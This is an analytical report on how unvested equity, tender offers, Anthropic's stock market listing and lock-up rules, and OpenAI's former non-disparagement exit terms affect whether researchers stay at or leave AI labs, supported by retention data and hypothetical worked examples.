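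Suppose 150 people normally leave a company each year. After a grant, 130 leave in each of the next three years and 210 in the fourth. The total over the four years is 600 with or without the grant, but with it, 60 people stay an average of two years longer. That could be well worth paying for, even though the company has not kept anyone permanently.

To check that the options caused the fall in turnover, Aldatmaz and colleagues used unexpected changes in the value of unvested options. NCEO's *New Data Show Broad-Based Option Plans Decrease Employee Turnover* reports another of their findings, which supports Oyer's theory. Companies usually lose more staff when share prices in their industry are rising, but those with broad option plans did not. An earlier draft of *The Option To Quit* found larger effects at market leaders, meaning companies with unusually high market shares, profit margins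 or valuations for their industry.

The data cover workplaces, so they don't show directly whether the people who left in the third year were those whose options had just vested. *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) used records for individual employees to compare how often people quit around their vesting dates. The timing of those dates was close to random, so a change in the quitting rate just after them would suggest that vesting mattered. Shortly after vesting, the rate was 88% to 239% higher than expected. If 1% of employees would normally have quit in a given month, between 1.9% and 3.4% did so.

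Gong and colleagues estimate that people put off leaving by three to five months. The spike in departures around vesting dates appeared only among those who left voluntarily, and it was larger for those whose unexercised options were worth more. The delay is much shorter than the two years in the invented example, partly because the spike shows only how long people postponed departures they were already planning. It leaves out anyone who never looked for another job because their equity made leaving seem pointless.

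Even a chief executive with an excellent job waiting may postpone a move until their equity vests. Jochem and colleagues' draft describes Angela Ahrendts, who announced in 2013 that she was leaving the fashion company Burberry to run Apple's shops but stayed for almost another year, until an £8 million equity grant vested.

### What should carry over to AI researchers

Equity should delay departures at AI labs too, because studies have found this effect among both executives and ordinary employees. But departures may not cluster around vesting dates as they did in Gong and colleagues' data. A researcher whose shares vest monthly gains by waiting for the next vesting date, but then faces the same choice again. Refresher grants also move the final vesting date later. Departures are more likely to cluster after large payments, such as a retention bonus, or when a company's whole workforce can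 first sell its shares. Economists have studied the second case among inventors at newly listed companies.

Oyer's theory also seems to fit AI labs well, since enthusiasm for AI raises both their share prices and the offers their researchers receive. Replacing a leading researcher is also unusually costly, because there are few possible replacements and the one who leaves may help a rival. But OpenAI still made counter-offers and a one-time award in 2025, so its equity had not fully protected it from the renegotiation that, in Oyer's theory, shares should help a company avoid. One reason may be that a private company's share price changes only when investors agree a new one, while a rival can raise its offers at any time. Shares also do less to keep researchers at a lab that falls behind while the rest of the industry booms, because its equity loses value just as its researchers are getting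 their best offers.

The sums are harder to compare. In the survey Oyer and Schaefer used, the median option grant to a middle manager was worth about one year's salary. The hypothetical AI researcher earns a salary of $500,000 and would forfeit $7.5 million of unvested shares by leaving, which is 15 years' salary. The gap with the chief executives is smaller when measured in equity pay. They could keep about one year's worth when their options vested early, while the researcher would forfeit two and a half years' worth at the current share price. But the effect may not grow in proportion to the money. Someone who already owns $50 million of shares may not care much about another $7.5 million, and none of these studies focuses on ordinary employees with that much wealth.

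Make-whole grants, which replace the pay a recruit forfeits by leaving, could weaken the effect considerably for moves between labs. If every new employer fully replaced forfeited pay, early vesting would not have made it cheaper for chief executives to change companies. The surge in departures after 2005 suggests that many chief executives could not count on full replacement or were not going to another employer. Rival AI labs have the money and motive to replace more of a researcher's equity than most companies would, so the results for chief executives may overstate how well equity stops researchers from joining them.

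Oyer's theory also implies that a boom makes it more expensive to leave for a university, a charity or a government agency. When AI share prices rise, researchers forfeit more by leaving. Rival labs' offers tend to rise as well, which offsets some of that increase, but a university's salary doesn't rise with share prices, so a researcher who leaves to teach bears all of it.

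## Have the packages held researchers at AI labs?

Some AI labs seem to keep their staff much better than others, and very large packages don't seem to have stopped the most sought-after researchers from moving. The evidence available to outsiders is limited to staff counts that data firms compile from public profiles, and to press reports of well-known people changing jobs. Economists could compare chief executives whose options vested early with others whose options didn't, but outsiders can't do the same for AI researchers because the labs don't publish who leaves or what each person gives up.

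### Who stays for two years

The most widely quoted figures come from an annual report on technology hiring by SignalFire, an American venture capital firm. SignalFire (2025) estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At a steady rate, about 11% of the remaining Anthropic group would have left each year, and about 18% of the OpenAI group.

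SignalFire took the figures from LinkedIn profiles, which people don't always update. Two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta in 2025 had not changed their public profiles when TechRepublic wrote about them that August. The figures also cover all employees, so they mix researchers with lawyers, recruiters and sales staff. Meta's figure is for the whole company because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI division separately.

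The Anthropic group was also very small. TechRepublic describes it as people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 in one year, apparently 2023. If the group had about 100 people, the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is only two people, which could easily be due to chance. The 13-point gap with OpenAI is harder to explain by chance. But people who joined a tiny company in 2021 may have little in common with most of the 5,300 who worked there in 2026.

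Two years is also only halfway through a standard four-year grant. Aldatmaz and colleagues found that turnover rose again in the third year after the option grants they studied, so a lab could have excellent two-year retention and still lose many of those people later.

SignalFire invests in AI start-ups and promotes its hiring data as a service to their founders, so it benefits from publishing striking figures. Its data can also support quite different headlines. Meta had the lowest retention of the four companies in the May 2025 report, but that August, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) used newer SignalFire data to rank Meta first among the large technology companies, with two engineers joining for each one who left. Semafor added that Anthropic and OpenAI were still too small and too new to assess their retention with confidence.

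SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and put the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic at nearly 11 to 1. It didn't publish the number of people behind either ratio. If the ratios compare raw numbers of moves, they depend heavily on the size of each company. For example, if a lab with 6,000 employees and a lab with 1,000 each lost 1% of their staff to the other, 60 people would move one way and 10 the other. The ratio would be 6 to 1, even though employees at both labs were equally likely to move. SignalFire acknowledged that some imbalance was to be expected, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and Google DeepMind had a larger staff with longer service.

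The next edition of the report, SignalFire (2026), gave no new retention rates for the labs, but it estimated that about 9% of engineers at 12 large technology companies leave each year. At that rate, about 83% would remain after two years. Anthropic's 80% doesn't look exceptional next to that, although the comparison is loose because technology companies were hiring much less in 2026, so their engineers had fewer places to go.

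### Arrivals and departures

Newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company, come closer to measuring researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki left out managers, executives, sales staff and other non-technical employees. It measured how many people joined each lab for every one who left.

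| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire, all staff) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki, research and engineering) | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in summer 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 | not reported |

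A lab can have a high ratio of arrivals to departures because few people leave or because it is hiring very fast, and Anthropic was growing faster than any of the others. The growth rates can be used to roughly separate these two effects. If Anthropic and OpenAI each grew in 2025 at their average yearly rate, Anthropic would have ended the year with 252 researchers and engineers for every 100 it started with. At 22 arrivals per departure, that means about 159 arrivals and 7 departures. OpenAI would have ended with 197, from about 118 arrivals and 21 departures.

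On this estimate, Anthropic lost people at about a third of OpenAI's rate, relative to each lab's size at the start of the year. So fast hiring explains some of Anthropic's high ratio, but probably not all of it. The estimate could be well off if either lab's growth in 2025 was far from its average. Anthropic also had more newcomers, and people seldom leave a job in their first few months.

Google DeepMind was still growing in 2026, but it was hiring about two people for each one who left, down from twelve three years earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the lab used to boast that nobody ever left. The lab's 78% retention rate in SignalFire's report covers people who joined by early 2023, before most of this decline.

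### The best-known moves

OpenAI lost the most people to Meta's recruiting drive in the summer of 2025. Keenable's *Meta pulled 22 researchers in 2025*, an automated tally of press reports, lists 15 researchers who went straight from OpenAI to Meta that year. The tally leaves out unannounced moves, so the true number was probably higher. According to TechRepublic, Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had lost a "few great people" but said none of its best had accepted Meta's offers.

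Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in the summer of 2026 that several of Meta's recruits had left soon after joining, some of them for OpenAI. Their contracts aren't public, but leaving that early would normally mean forfeiting most of a four-year package.

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded in February 2025 by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year. Murati had brought about 20 people with her from OpenAI, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*, and investors valued the company at $12 billion within months. Andrew Tulloch had left for Meta by October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng was the fourth to leave, and Axios, citing The Information, reported that she was also going back to OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence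 lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in June 2025.

In June 2026 Google lost two of its most prominent researchers within 48 hours. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. The Insider's *Из Google в Anthropic переходят еще два ключевых исследователя ИИ*, relaying a Bloomberg report, said a British non-compete prevented Jumper from starting until 2027, a delay of at least six months.

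Rivals most want researchers with famous results, and employers have kept these researchers at below-average rates. Meta's 2023 Llama paper had 14 authors, only three of whom still worked there by August 2025. The AlphaFold2 paper named 29 authors, 13 of whom had left Google DeepMind by August 2026. Both employers pay in publicly traded shares, so a rival knows roughly the value of the shares it would have to replace.

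### Is it the money?

Meta's recruiting in 2025 is consistent with researchers going to the highest bidder. Pay alone explains the quick exits less well, unless OpenAI or another lab outbid Meta for the same people soon afterwards. Meta also had the lowest ratio of arrivals to departures of the three labs with 2025 figures, in the year it made the largest offers. However, that ratio covers far more people than the handful who received those offers, and some of Meta's other researchers may have left because they didn't receive one.

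Anthropic refused to compete on these terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the *Big Technology Podcast* in July 2025 that the company assigns each recruit to a level that determines their pay. Entrepreneur's *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* quoted him as saying "we don't negotiate that level because we think it's unfair". He also refused to make counter-offers. He thought an employee did not deserve ten times the pay of an equally skilled colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick their name. He said many of his staff had turned Meta down, some without speaking to Zuckerberg, and that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", by which he meant alignment with a mission.

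The press reported few departures from Anthropic to Meta, which supports his account of what happened but is weaker evidence for his explanation. An employer has an obvious interest in saying that its staff stay out of conviction, and Anthropic's staff also held shares that were about to become far more valuable. An employee who turned down a $50 million package from Meta and kept $5 million of unvested Anthropic shares, valued at the $5.61 that investors paid in March 2025, would have had shares worth about $74 million at the listing price of $83. The employee couldn't have known that in 2025, but many people at the company presumably expected the price to rise, so the decision to stay doesn't show whether the motive was loyalty or optimism about the shares.

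A lab can also win researchers without matching a rival's offer if they expect its shares to grow faster. Suppose Google offers a researcher $4 million in shares that the researcher expects to rise by half, and a private lab offers $2 million in shares that the researcher expects to triple. The researcher would then expect either grant to be worth $6 million. Three current and two former Google DeepMind employees told Nolan that the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they listed was one of the reasons people were leaving. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Another 21% went to Meta, which had been listed for years, so the prospect of a listing can't explain all the departures.

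Four co-founders left Thinking Machines, which is awkward for this theory because co-founders of a young company have more to gain from a rise in its value than almost anyone. *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) suggests that Zoph and Metz may have preferred a more certain payoff at OpenAI. That would be consistent with the theory if they had lost confidence in the start-up. But almost any move can be explained afterwards by guessing what people privately expected. Weng said she left because being a co-founder was damaging her health and she wanted a narrower role.

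The Google DeepMind employees also gave reasons unrelated to shares, including falling morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Several said the lab had once done open-ended research and now worked mainly on Gemini. It had also tightened its rules on publishing, with a six-month embargo on some papers. According to The Insider, Google reassigned computing power from Shazeer's project to a team in London shortly before his departure became public. A researcher who cares mainly about running large experiments might mind that more than a pay cut.

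Researchers also often leave in groups. Jumper's colleagues followed him to Anthropic, and another Thinking Machines researcher returned to OpenAI with Zoph and Metz. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that an unusually large number of people were leaving Google DeepMind to start companies and taking friends with them. A retention bonus can give one person a financial reason to stay, but it can't replace colleagues who have already left. Losing one admired researcher may therefore make the rest of the team more expensive to keep.

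These explanations are difficult to separate because Anthropic's shares were rising at the same time as many people admired its models and it attracted staff who cared about AI safety. A fair test of whether the mission keeps researchers would need a lab with a similar mission and a falling share price, and so far there hasn't been one.

### Amodei's later concern

By the summer of 2026, Amodei had expressed concern that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. This rests on one anonymous source, but Anthropic's reported interview questions suggest the same concern. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company was asking candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero.

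Amodei's two positions are compatible because money can attract people who have no commitment to a mission, even if it can't buy that commitment. When Anthropic was small and its shares were hard to value, a researcher's decision to turn down a higher salary elsewhere and join was some evidence of their motives. By 2026 Anthropic's jobs were among the best-paid in the industry, so accepting one was much weaker evidence.

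The interview question is a weak substitute because candidates can guess the answer the company wants. Some were reportedly spending more than $4,000 on coaching to get hired there. One candidate wrote on the anonymous workplace site Blind that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock fell to zero, which may have been more honest than an enthusiastic yes. An employee's behaviour when real money is at stake would be better evidence, but a company can't observe that before hiring them.

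### Do shares hold people in the industry?

If make-whole grants come mostly from rival labs, unvested equity should discourage researchers from leaving the industry more than from moving within it. The evidence on moves between labs fits this. Researchers have repeatedly switched labs, often within a year or two, despite packages designed to keep them. The equity may still have had an effect, since more people might have moved without it.

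It remains an inference that few researchers leave for employers without valuable shares. Neither SignalFire nor Zeki has published how many researchers left labs for universities, non-profits or government. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI hired 60% of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, but the other 40% could have gone to Microsoft, start-ups or universities, or taken no new job. Few of the well-known departures were to employers without valuable shares, but moves between companies get far more press attention than a researcher's return to teaching.

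Even a complete list of where leavers went wouldn't show whether the packages had held researchers. If only 2% of leavers went to universities, unvested shares might be keeping researchers from moving there, or researchers might prefer a lab's salaries, computing power and research problems. A better test would compare how often researchers left for lower-paid work before and after a sudden rise in their lab's share price, and check whether those with the most unvested equity became less likely to go. The comparison would also need to separate safety staff from everyone else, because they may have more reason to want a job in government or at an independent institute. The published retention figures don't make that distinction.

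## Do tender offers and stock market listings free people to leave?

A researcher at a private lab can own several million dollars of vested shares and still have only a salary to live on. Resigning ends the salary, though the researcher keeps the shares. When the lab arranges a tender offer or lists on a stock market, the researcher can sell some of them and afford to take a job that pays much less. But the lab largely decides who may sell, how much and when. An employee who expects a better chance to sell next year has a reason to wait until then to leave.

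### What cash does to the decision

The hypothetical researcher has 15,000 vested shares worth $4.5 million, 25,000 unvested shares worth $7.5 million, a salary of $500,000 and an offer of $200,000 from a university. If the lab lets staff sell a fifth of their vested shares, the researcher receives $900,000 before tax, enough to cover the difference between the two salaries for three years. Resigning would still forfeit all $7.5 million of unvested shares, but the sale makes the researcher better able to afford that loss.

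A tender offer can also remove a reason to leave. Meta and Google pay in publicly traded shares, so a researcher at a private lab who wants to buy a house might move to one of them just to be paid in shares they can sell. If the private lab holds a tender offer, that researcher can sell shares without changing jobs.

Sales also make employees value their unvested shares more highly. A cautious employee who has never seen a colleague sell might value the 25,000 unvested shares at half their official price, or $3.75 million. After seeing colleagues receive the full price in cash, the same employee may value them at $7.5 million and be less willing to give them up.

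The rules on who can sell also affect how free people are to leave. OpenAI's sale in late 2024 required the shares to be more than two years old, while Anthropic's 2025 sale required the seller to have worked there for at least two years. Shares keep ageing after their owner resigns, so someone who left OpenAI after 18 months could hope to qualify six months later, as long as the company let former employees take part (its agreements once gave it the power to exclude them). Someone who left Anthropic after 18 months could never have qualified on the 2025 terms, but staying another six months would have made them eligible, even if no more of their equity vested in that time.

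A cap on how much each person can sell also gives the wealthiest employees a reason to wait. With a limit of $10 million per tender offer, someone with $50 million of vested shares needs five offers to sell them all. If the lab holds one a year and doesn't guarantee the next, that person has to stay on good terms with the lab for years, whether or not they still work there.

### The sales so far

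OpenAI and Anthropic have held several large share sales since late 2024. An earlier OpenAI sale was pending when the company's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The terms of Anthropic's 2025 sale come from The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, which relays a report by The Information.

| Sale | Size | Most one person could sell | Who could sell | Buyer |
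|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2024 | up to $1.5bn | $10m | current and former staff, with shares over two years old | SoftBank |
| Anthropic, 2025 | several hundred million dollars | 20% of holdings, up to $2m | current and former staff with two years' service | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6bn | $30m | current and former staff, with shares over two years old | outside investors |
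| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.66bn (179.9m shares at $25.91) | unclear | employees | outside investors |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about $7bn, at a company valuation of $852bn | unclear | employees | OpenAI |

More than 600 people sold shares in OpenAI's October 2025 sale, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion in total, and the others received about $8 million each on average. If one of the others kept $5 million after tax and earned 4% a year on it, the income would be $200,000 a year, the same as the university salary in the example. For most of these 600 people, a low salary would no longer be a serious obstacle to leaving.

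The sellers were a minority, though. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees at the end of 2025, and some of the sellers may already have left. A two-year rule excludes most staff at any fast-growing company. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so fewer than one in five employees could have met the 2025 service rule by then. The newest staff, who usually have the most unvested equity, are the least likely to have sold.

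OpenAI's staff will probably depend on tender offers for some time. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI doesn't plan to list before 2027. When OpenAI is also the buyer, as it was in August 2026, its employees depend on it for the price and the money as well as permission to sell.

### Why employees turn down cash

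In 2026, Anthropic's employees sold less than the $6 billion of shares that investors had hoped to buy, and held on to the rest of their shares ahead of the listing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Ben's Bites' *Sources*. OpenAI's October 2025 sale also totaled well below the $10.3 billion the company was reportedly ready to allow.

The simplest reason not to sell is that the price may rise. An Anthropic employee who sold the maximum of $2 million in 2025, at the $5.61 a share that investors had paid that March, gave up about 356,000 shares. At the listing price of $83, those shares would have been worth nearly $30 million. Colleagues who remembered that sale had good reason to hesitate in April 2026, when a listing seemed close. The shares that investors wanted but couldn't get were worth about $1.3 billion that month and $4.3 billion at the listing price.

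Selling also brings forward the tax on any gain. At Anthropic, an employee who sells shares can't donate them later and have the company match the gift, which matters to people who plan to give away most of their wealth. Since pay in shares attracts people who are optimistic about the company, a lab's employees are likely to think its shares are worth more than investors will pay.

If an employee turns down a chance to sell shares for cash, a lack of money probably isn't what keeps them in the job. Expecting the share price to rise gives them a reason to stay only if they have unvested shares, because they can keep their vested shares after leaving and still gain from a rise.

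### What Anthropic's listing allowed

Anthropic's listing was much larger than any of these sales. The company sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, and existing shareholders sold another 24 million (Anthropic, 2026). The total had risen to 1.127 billion shares when the offering closed, because the banks running the sale used their right to buy more (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November.

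Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the employees' combined equity at $232 billion. Like NDTV Profit's average of $44 million each, that total includes equity they had yet to earn, so it greatly overstates what they could sell. Hill, a share marketplace, estimated that about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the staff, held stakes worth more than $1 million, according to a CNN report relayed by 24 Chasa in *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026). Sacra had estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees had that much in vested equity. If both estimates are roughly right, more than 2,000 employees with stakes above $1 million would have fallen below that amount if they had resigned.

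Most companies that go public make their employees wait three to six months before selling any shares. Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their eligible holdings on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the maximum in the final prospectus was 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the listing price. The lock-up then releases more shares in stages.

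| When holders may sell | Maximum number of shares |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315m |
| 15 December 2026 | 303m |
| 5 January 2027 | 303m |
| 19 January 2027 | 353m |
| 2 February 2027 | 353m |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7bn |
| After the results for January to March 2027, or by 17 May 2027 | about 3.0bn |

The last row comes from *Anthropic Aktie*, a German market report. Further releases follow during 2027. Articles based on earlier versions of the prospectus give slightly different numbers, such as 316 million for the first day. The first-day release was for directors, staff, former staff and consultants. The later totals also include investors, so they don't show how much employees can sell on each date.

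Employees' next large release covers another 35% of their shares. Mint reports that it will follow the company's first quarterly results, early in 2027. The final prospectus ties the release of 1.7 billion shares to the annual results for 2026. This is probably the same event, because results for the first quarter of 2027 are unlikely to appear before April. The 1.7 billion is also large enough to include the employees' shares. If 315 million shares are 10% of the eligible holdings, 35% would be about 1.1 billion.

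An employee with 100,000 eligible shares could therefore sell 10,000 on the first day and 35,000 a few months later. At $83 a share, the first sale would raise $830,000 and the second about $2.9 million. The second sum would make it much easier to take a badly paid job, so an employee who needs money to leave has a reason to wait until the annual results.

The founders have to wait longer to sell the shares they kept, but the wait may matter little to them because they already sold 23.6 million shares in the offering. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, puts the proceeds at $1.96 billion, an average of $280 million for each of the seven. Financial Express reports that they can sell up to 29% of their remaining shares after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or 180 days after the prospectus if that comes sooner. The rest stay locked up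 until the third-quarter results or the 365th day.

### A lock-up doesn't reward staying

Employees who leave before a lock-up ends keep their vested shares. A lock-up only delays sales, and it applies to former employees as well as current ones. People often overlook this when they say that employees are waiting for a lock-up to end before they leave.

Suppose two colleagues at Anthropic each had 50,000 vested and 30,000 unvested shares on the day of the listing, and one resigned the next morning. Both would still own their 50,000 vested shares and could sell them on the same dates. The one who resigned would lose the 30,000 unvested shares, worth about $2.5 million at the listing price, with or without a lock-up. If the other left after the lock-up ended, they would also lose any shares that were still unvested.

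A lock-up can still delay the departure of employees who need the money from their shares. They may have to keep working for a few more months, while colleagues with savings can resign during the lock-up and wait for the sale dates at home or in another job. The employees who are delayed often have the smallest holdings.

The listing met the second condition on most of the RSU grants employees held, leaving only the service requirement. That gave employees shares to sell, but it also made the unearned part of each grant more certain, and so more costly to give up.

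### Sales planned months ahead

Most listed technology companies bar employees from trading at certain times, typically before results come out, and let them sell freely the rest of the year. Anthropic chose a stricter system for most of its staff. In August 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* relayed a report that the company was considering this system, and Mint, citing Business Insider, described the terms at the listing.

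After the 10% and 35% windows, employees can sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, named after a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. The employee sets out in writing how many shares to sell, at what price and when. Anthropic's staff can set up a plan only during a five-day period around each set of quarterly results. The SEC requires at least 30 days between setting up a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees.

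Companies usually reserve these plans for senior executives, according to Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser at Aspiriant whose clients include Anthropic employees. She said the system would make it easier for Anthropic's leaders to discuss confidential finances with staff, because employees who had set their sales in advance couldn't trade on what they heard. The plans also stop people from panic selling after a bad headline.

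For someone thinking of leaving, the main effect is delay. Suppose Anthropic publishes quarterly results in early May, and an employee with no trading plan decides in March to take a job at a charity. The employee can't set up a plan until May, and the first sale would come in July. An employee who sets up a plan well in advance, to sell a few thousand shares every month, avoids this delay and gradually becomes less dependent on the company. People who have never thought about leaving are less likely to have set one up.

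Employees might even be able to sell their shares sooner by resigning. A company's trading rules usually stop applying to people soon after they leave, though insider trading law still applies. Once their shares are released from the lock-up, former employees may be able to sell on any day, while current employees wait for the next planned date. If Anthropic's rules work this way, the plans give employees with a lot of vested shares a small reason to leave.

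### Did unsaleable shares keep people at Anthropic?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has suggested that tender offers and stock market listings freed people to leave. Employees keep their vested shares when they leave, so the effect he describes would have to come from those who lacked the cash to leave, or who thought the company would treat them better in a future sale if they still worked there. The listing condition on restricted stock units (RSUs) may have added to the effect.

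Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, gave CNN a different explanation. He said staff turnover at Anthropic had been very low, and that people had been deterred from leaving because the company was obviously rising fast and they knew what they would miss. On this account, the growing value of unvested shares kept people there, and would have done so even if they could have sold their vested shares every day.

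The April 2026 tender offer supports Benson's explanation over Karpathy's. Employees left more than $1 billion of investors' money unused, so a shortage of cash can't have been the main reason most of them stayed. Karpathy's explanation may still hold for employees who didn't qualify for the sale, or who sold the maximum allowed and wanted to sell more.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't settle whether cash frees people to leave. OpenAI has held larger share sales and kept fewer of its staff for two years, 67% against Anthropic's 80%, according to SignalFire. But those figures cover people who joined by early 2023, and most of them had completed their two years, or left, before OpenAI's two largest sales.

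### When other companies listed

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), by the finance economist Shai Bernstein, is the most relevant research on listings. It examines what happens to a company's inventors and inventions after it lists. Simply comparing companies before and after listing would be misleading, because many list just after a run of successful work, and their following years would probably look worse even if they had stayed private.

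Bernstein therefore studied companies that filed to list in the United States between 1985 and 2003, and compared those that listed with those that withdrew and stayed private. Companies that withdraw may be weaker, which would distort that comparison too. To address this, he used the movement of the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing. When the index falls in those months, more companies withdraw, including good ones. As a result, one company may list while a similar one stays private, mainly because the second filed at a bad time.

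One study used patents to track individual inventors and estimated that they were about 18% more likely to leave companies that listed than similar companies that stayed private. The inventors who stayed after a listing produced less influential work than before. Overall, the listed companies' later patents attracted about 40% fewer citations than those of the private companies. The listed companies also hired more new inventors and bought more technology from outside, which made up for some of the loss.

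This is good evidence that a listing can lead inventors to leave, but it doesn't isolate the effect of being able to sell shares. A listing also brings quarterly results, new shareholders and often a more cautious choice of projects. Any of these might drive an inventor away, and Bernstein's estimate combines them all. The estimate also relies on patents, which show a move only if the inventor patents something again for another employer. Someone who used the money to retire, or to work on policy at a charity, would not be counted as a leaver. This omission matters because golden handcuffs should have their strongest effect on researchers who want to leave the industry altogether.

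Anthropic is also far larger than most of the companies in the sample. It has grown so quickly that a rise in departures could be hard to see in its staff numbers, particularly if it spends some of the money it raised on hiring, as the companies Bernstein studied did. According to Zeki, 22 people joined Anthropic in research and engineering for every one who left in 2025. If departures doubled and hiring didn't change, the ratio would still be 11 to 1, higher than at any other lab in the 2025 figures.

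### The first two weeks

By early December 2026, Anthropic's shares had traded for only two weeks, too short a time to show any effect on departures. Employees had been able to sell only a tenth of their eligible shares, and most of those who wanted cash had a much larger sale to wait for. Early reports covered the share price and the number of new millionaires, but not how many people had left. The number of employees who sold on the first day is also unknown. MarketWatch reports that 857 million shares changed hands, but that total doesn't separate employees from other sellers.

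The share price did change what employees would lose by leaving. The shares opened at $111.50 and, according to Gulf News, closed the first day at about $97, 17.1% above the listing price. They closed at $88.30 the next day. By the following Tuesday they had fallen as low as $80.01, and Tangermann reports a further 8% fall on the Wednesday. An employee leaving with 10,000 unvested shares would have given up about $1.1 million at the opening price, but about $800,000 at Tuesday's low.

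If more people leave Anthropic in 2027, the cause will be hard to identify. Employees will be able to sell far more of their shares after the annual results, so more of them should be able to afford to leave. If the share price stays low, they will also forfeit less value in unvested equity by leaving, and recent recruits whose grants were priced near $71 may have gained almost nothing. In that case, Karpathy's explanation and Benson's would both predict more departures.

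## Can a company use equity already earned to keep leavers quiet?

Employees who resign normally keep their vested shares, but until May 2024, those at OpenAI could not be sure they would. The company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise it, and warned them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused.

Piper (2024) revealed OpenAI's exit agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on the news site Vox. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, she wrote that the agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity.

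### The exit papers

Five days later, Vox published some of the documents. In a separation letter, OpenAI told leavers to sign a release of claims, normally a promise not to sue, within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested profit participation units. The release came with the ban on criticism. In two cases, OpenAI gave the leaver only seven days to sign. When one of them asked for another week to get legal advice, a company representative insisted on the original deadline.

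The founding documents of the company that held the employees' units also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and decide who took part in tender offers.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Most leavers signed anyway.

### Why this differs from golden handcuffs

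The hypothetical researcher would forfeit $7.5 million of unvested shares by resigning from a lab with ordinary exit terms. Under terms like OpenAI's, refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement could also cost the researcher $4.5 million of vested shares, for a total loss of $12 million. A rival lab may offer a make-whole grant to replace the unvested shares, but it has little reason to pay another $4.5 million so that the researcher can criticise a former employer.

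Vested shares, unlike unvested ones, are pay for work already done. A company that withholds them until the researcher promises to stay quiet is setting a condition on pay it already owes. Piper noticed that in the contract, the leaver's reward for signing was permission to keep their own vested equity.

As the researcher's shares vest, the pressure to stay weakens and the pressure to keep quiet grows. After four years with no refresher grants, the researcher has nothing left to vest and can leave without forfeiting anything. But the threat to vested equity would then cover all 40,000 shares, worth $12 million at $300 each. This threat is largest for the people who have stayed longest, who may also know the most about the company's failings. It continues after they leave, for as long as they hold the shares. If the price doubles two years later, so does the amount they could lose by speaking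 out.

OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but the threat could still have worked, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if people give in to it. Someone who saw only a one-in-five chance of losing $4.5 million by refusing to sign would still have faced an expected loss of $900,000, in exchange for keeping a right to criticise that they might never use. So it would be unfair to conclude that everyone who signed was greedy or had nothing to say.

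### Equity with no buyer

One former employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different threat. If he didn't sign, he would be ineligible for future tender offers and any other sale the company arranged.

OpenAI's units had no public market, so a former employee excluded from its tender offers might have been unable to sell for years. The company could have left him with equity he couldn't yet turn into cash while truthfully saying that it had taken nothing away.

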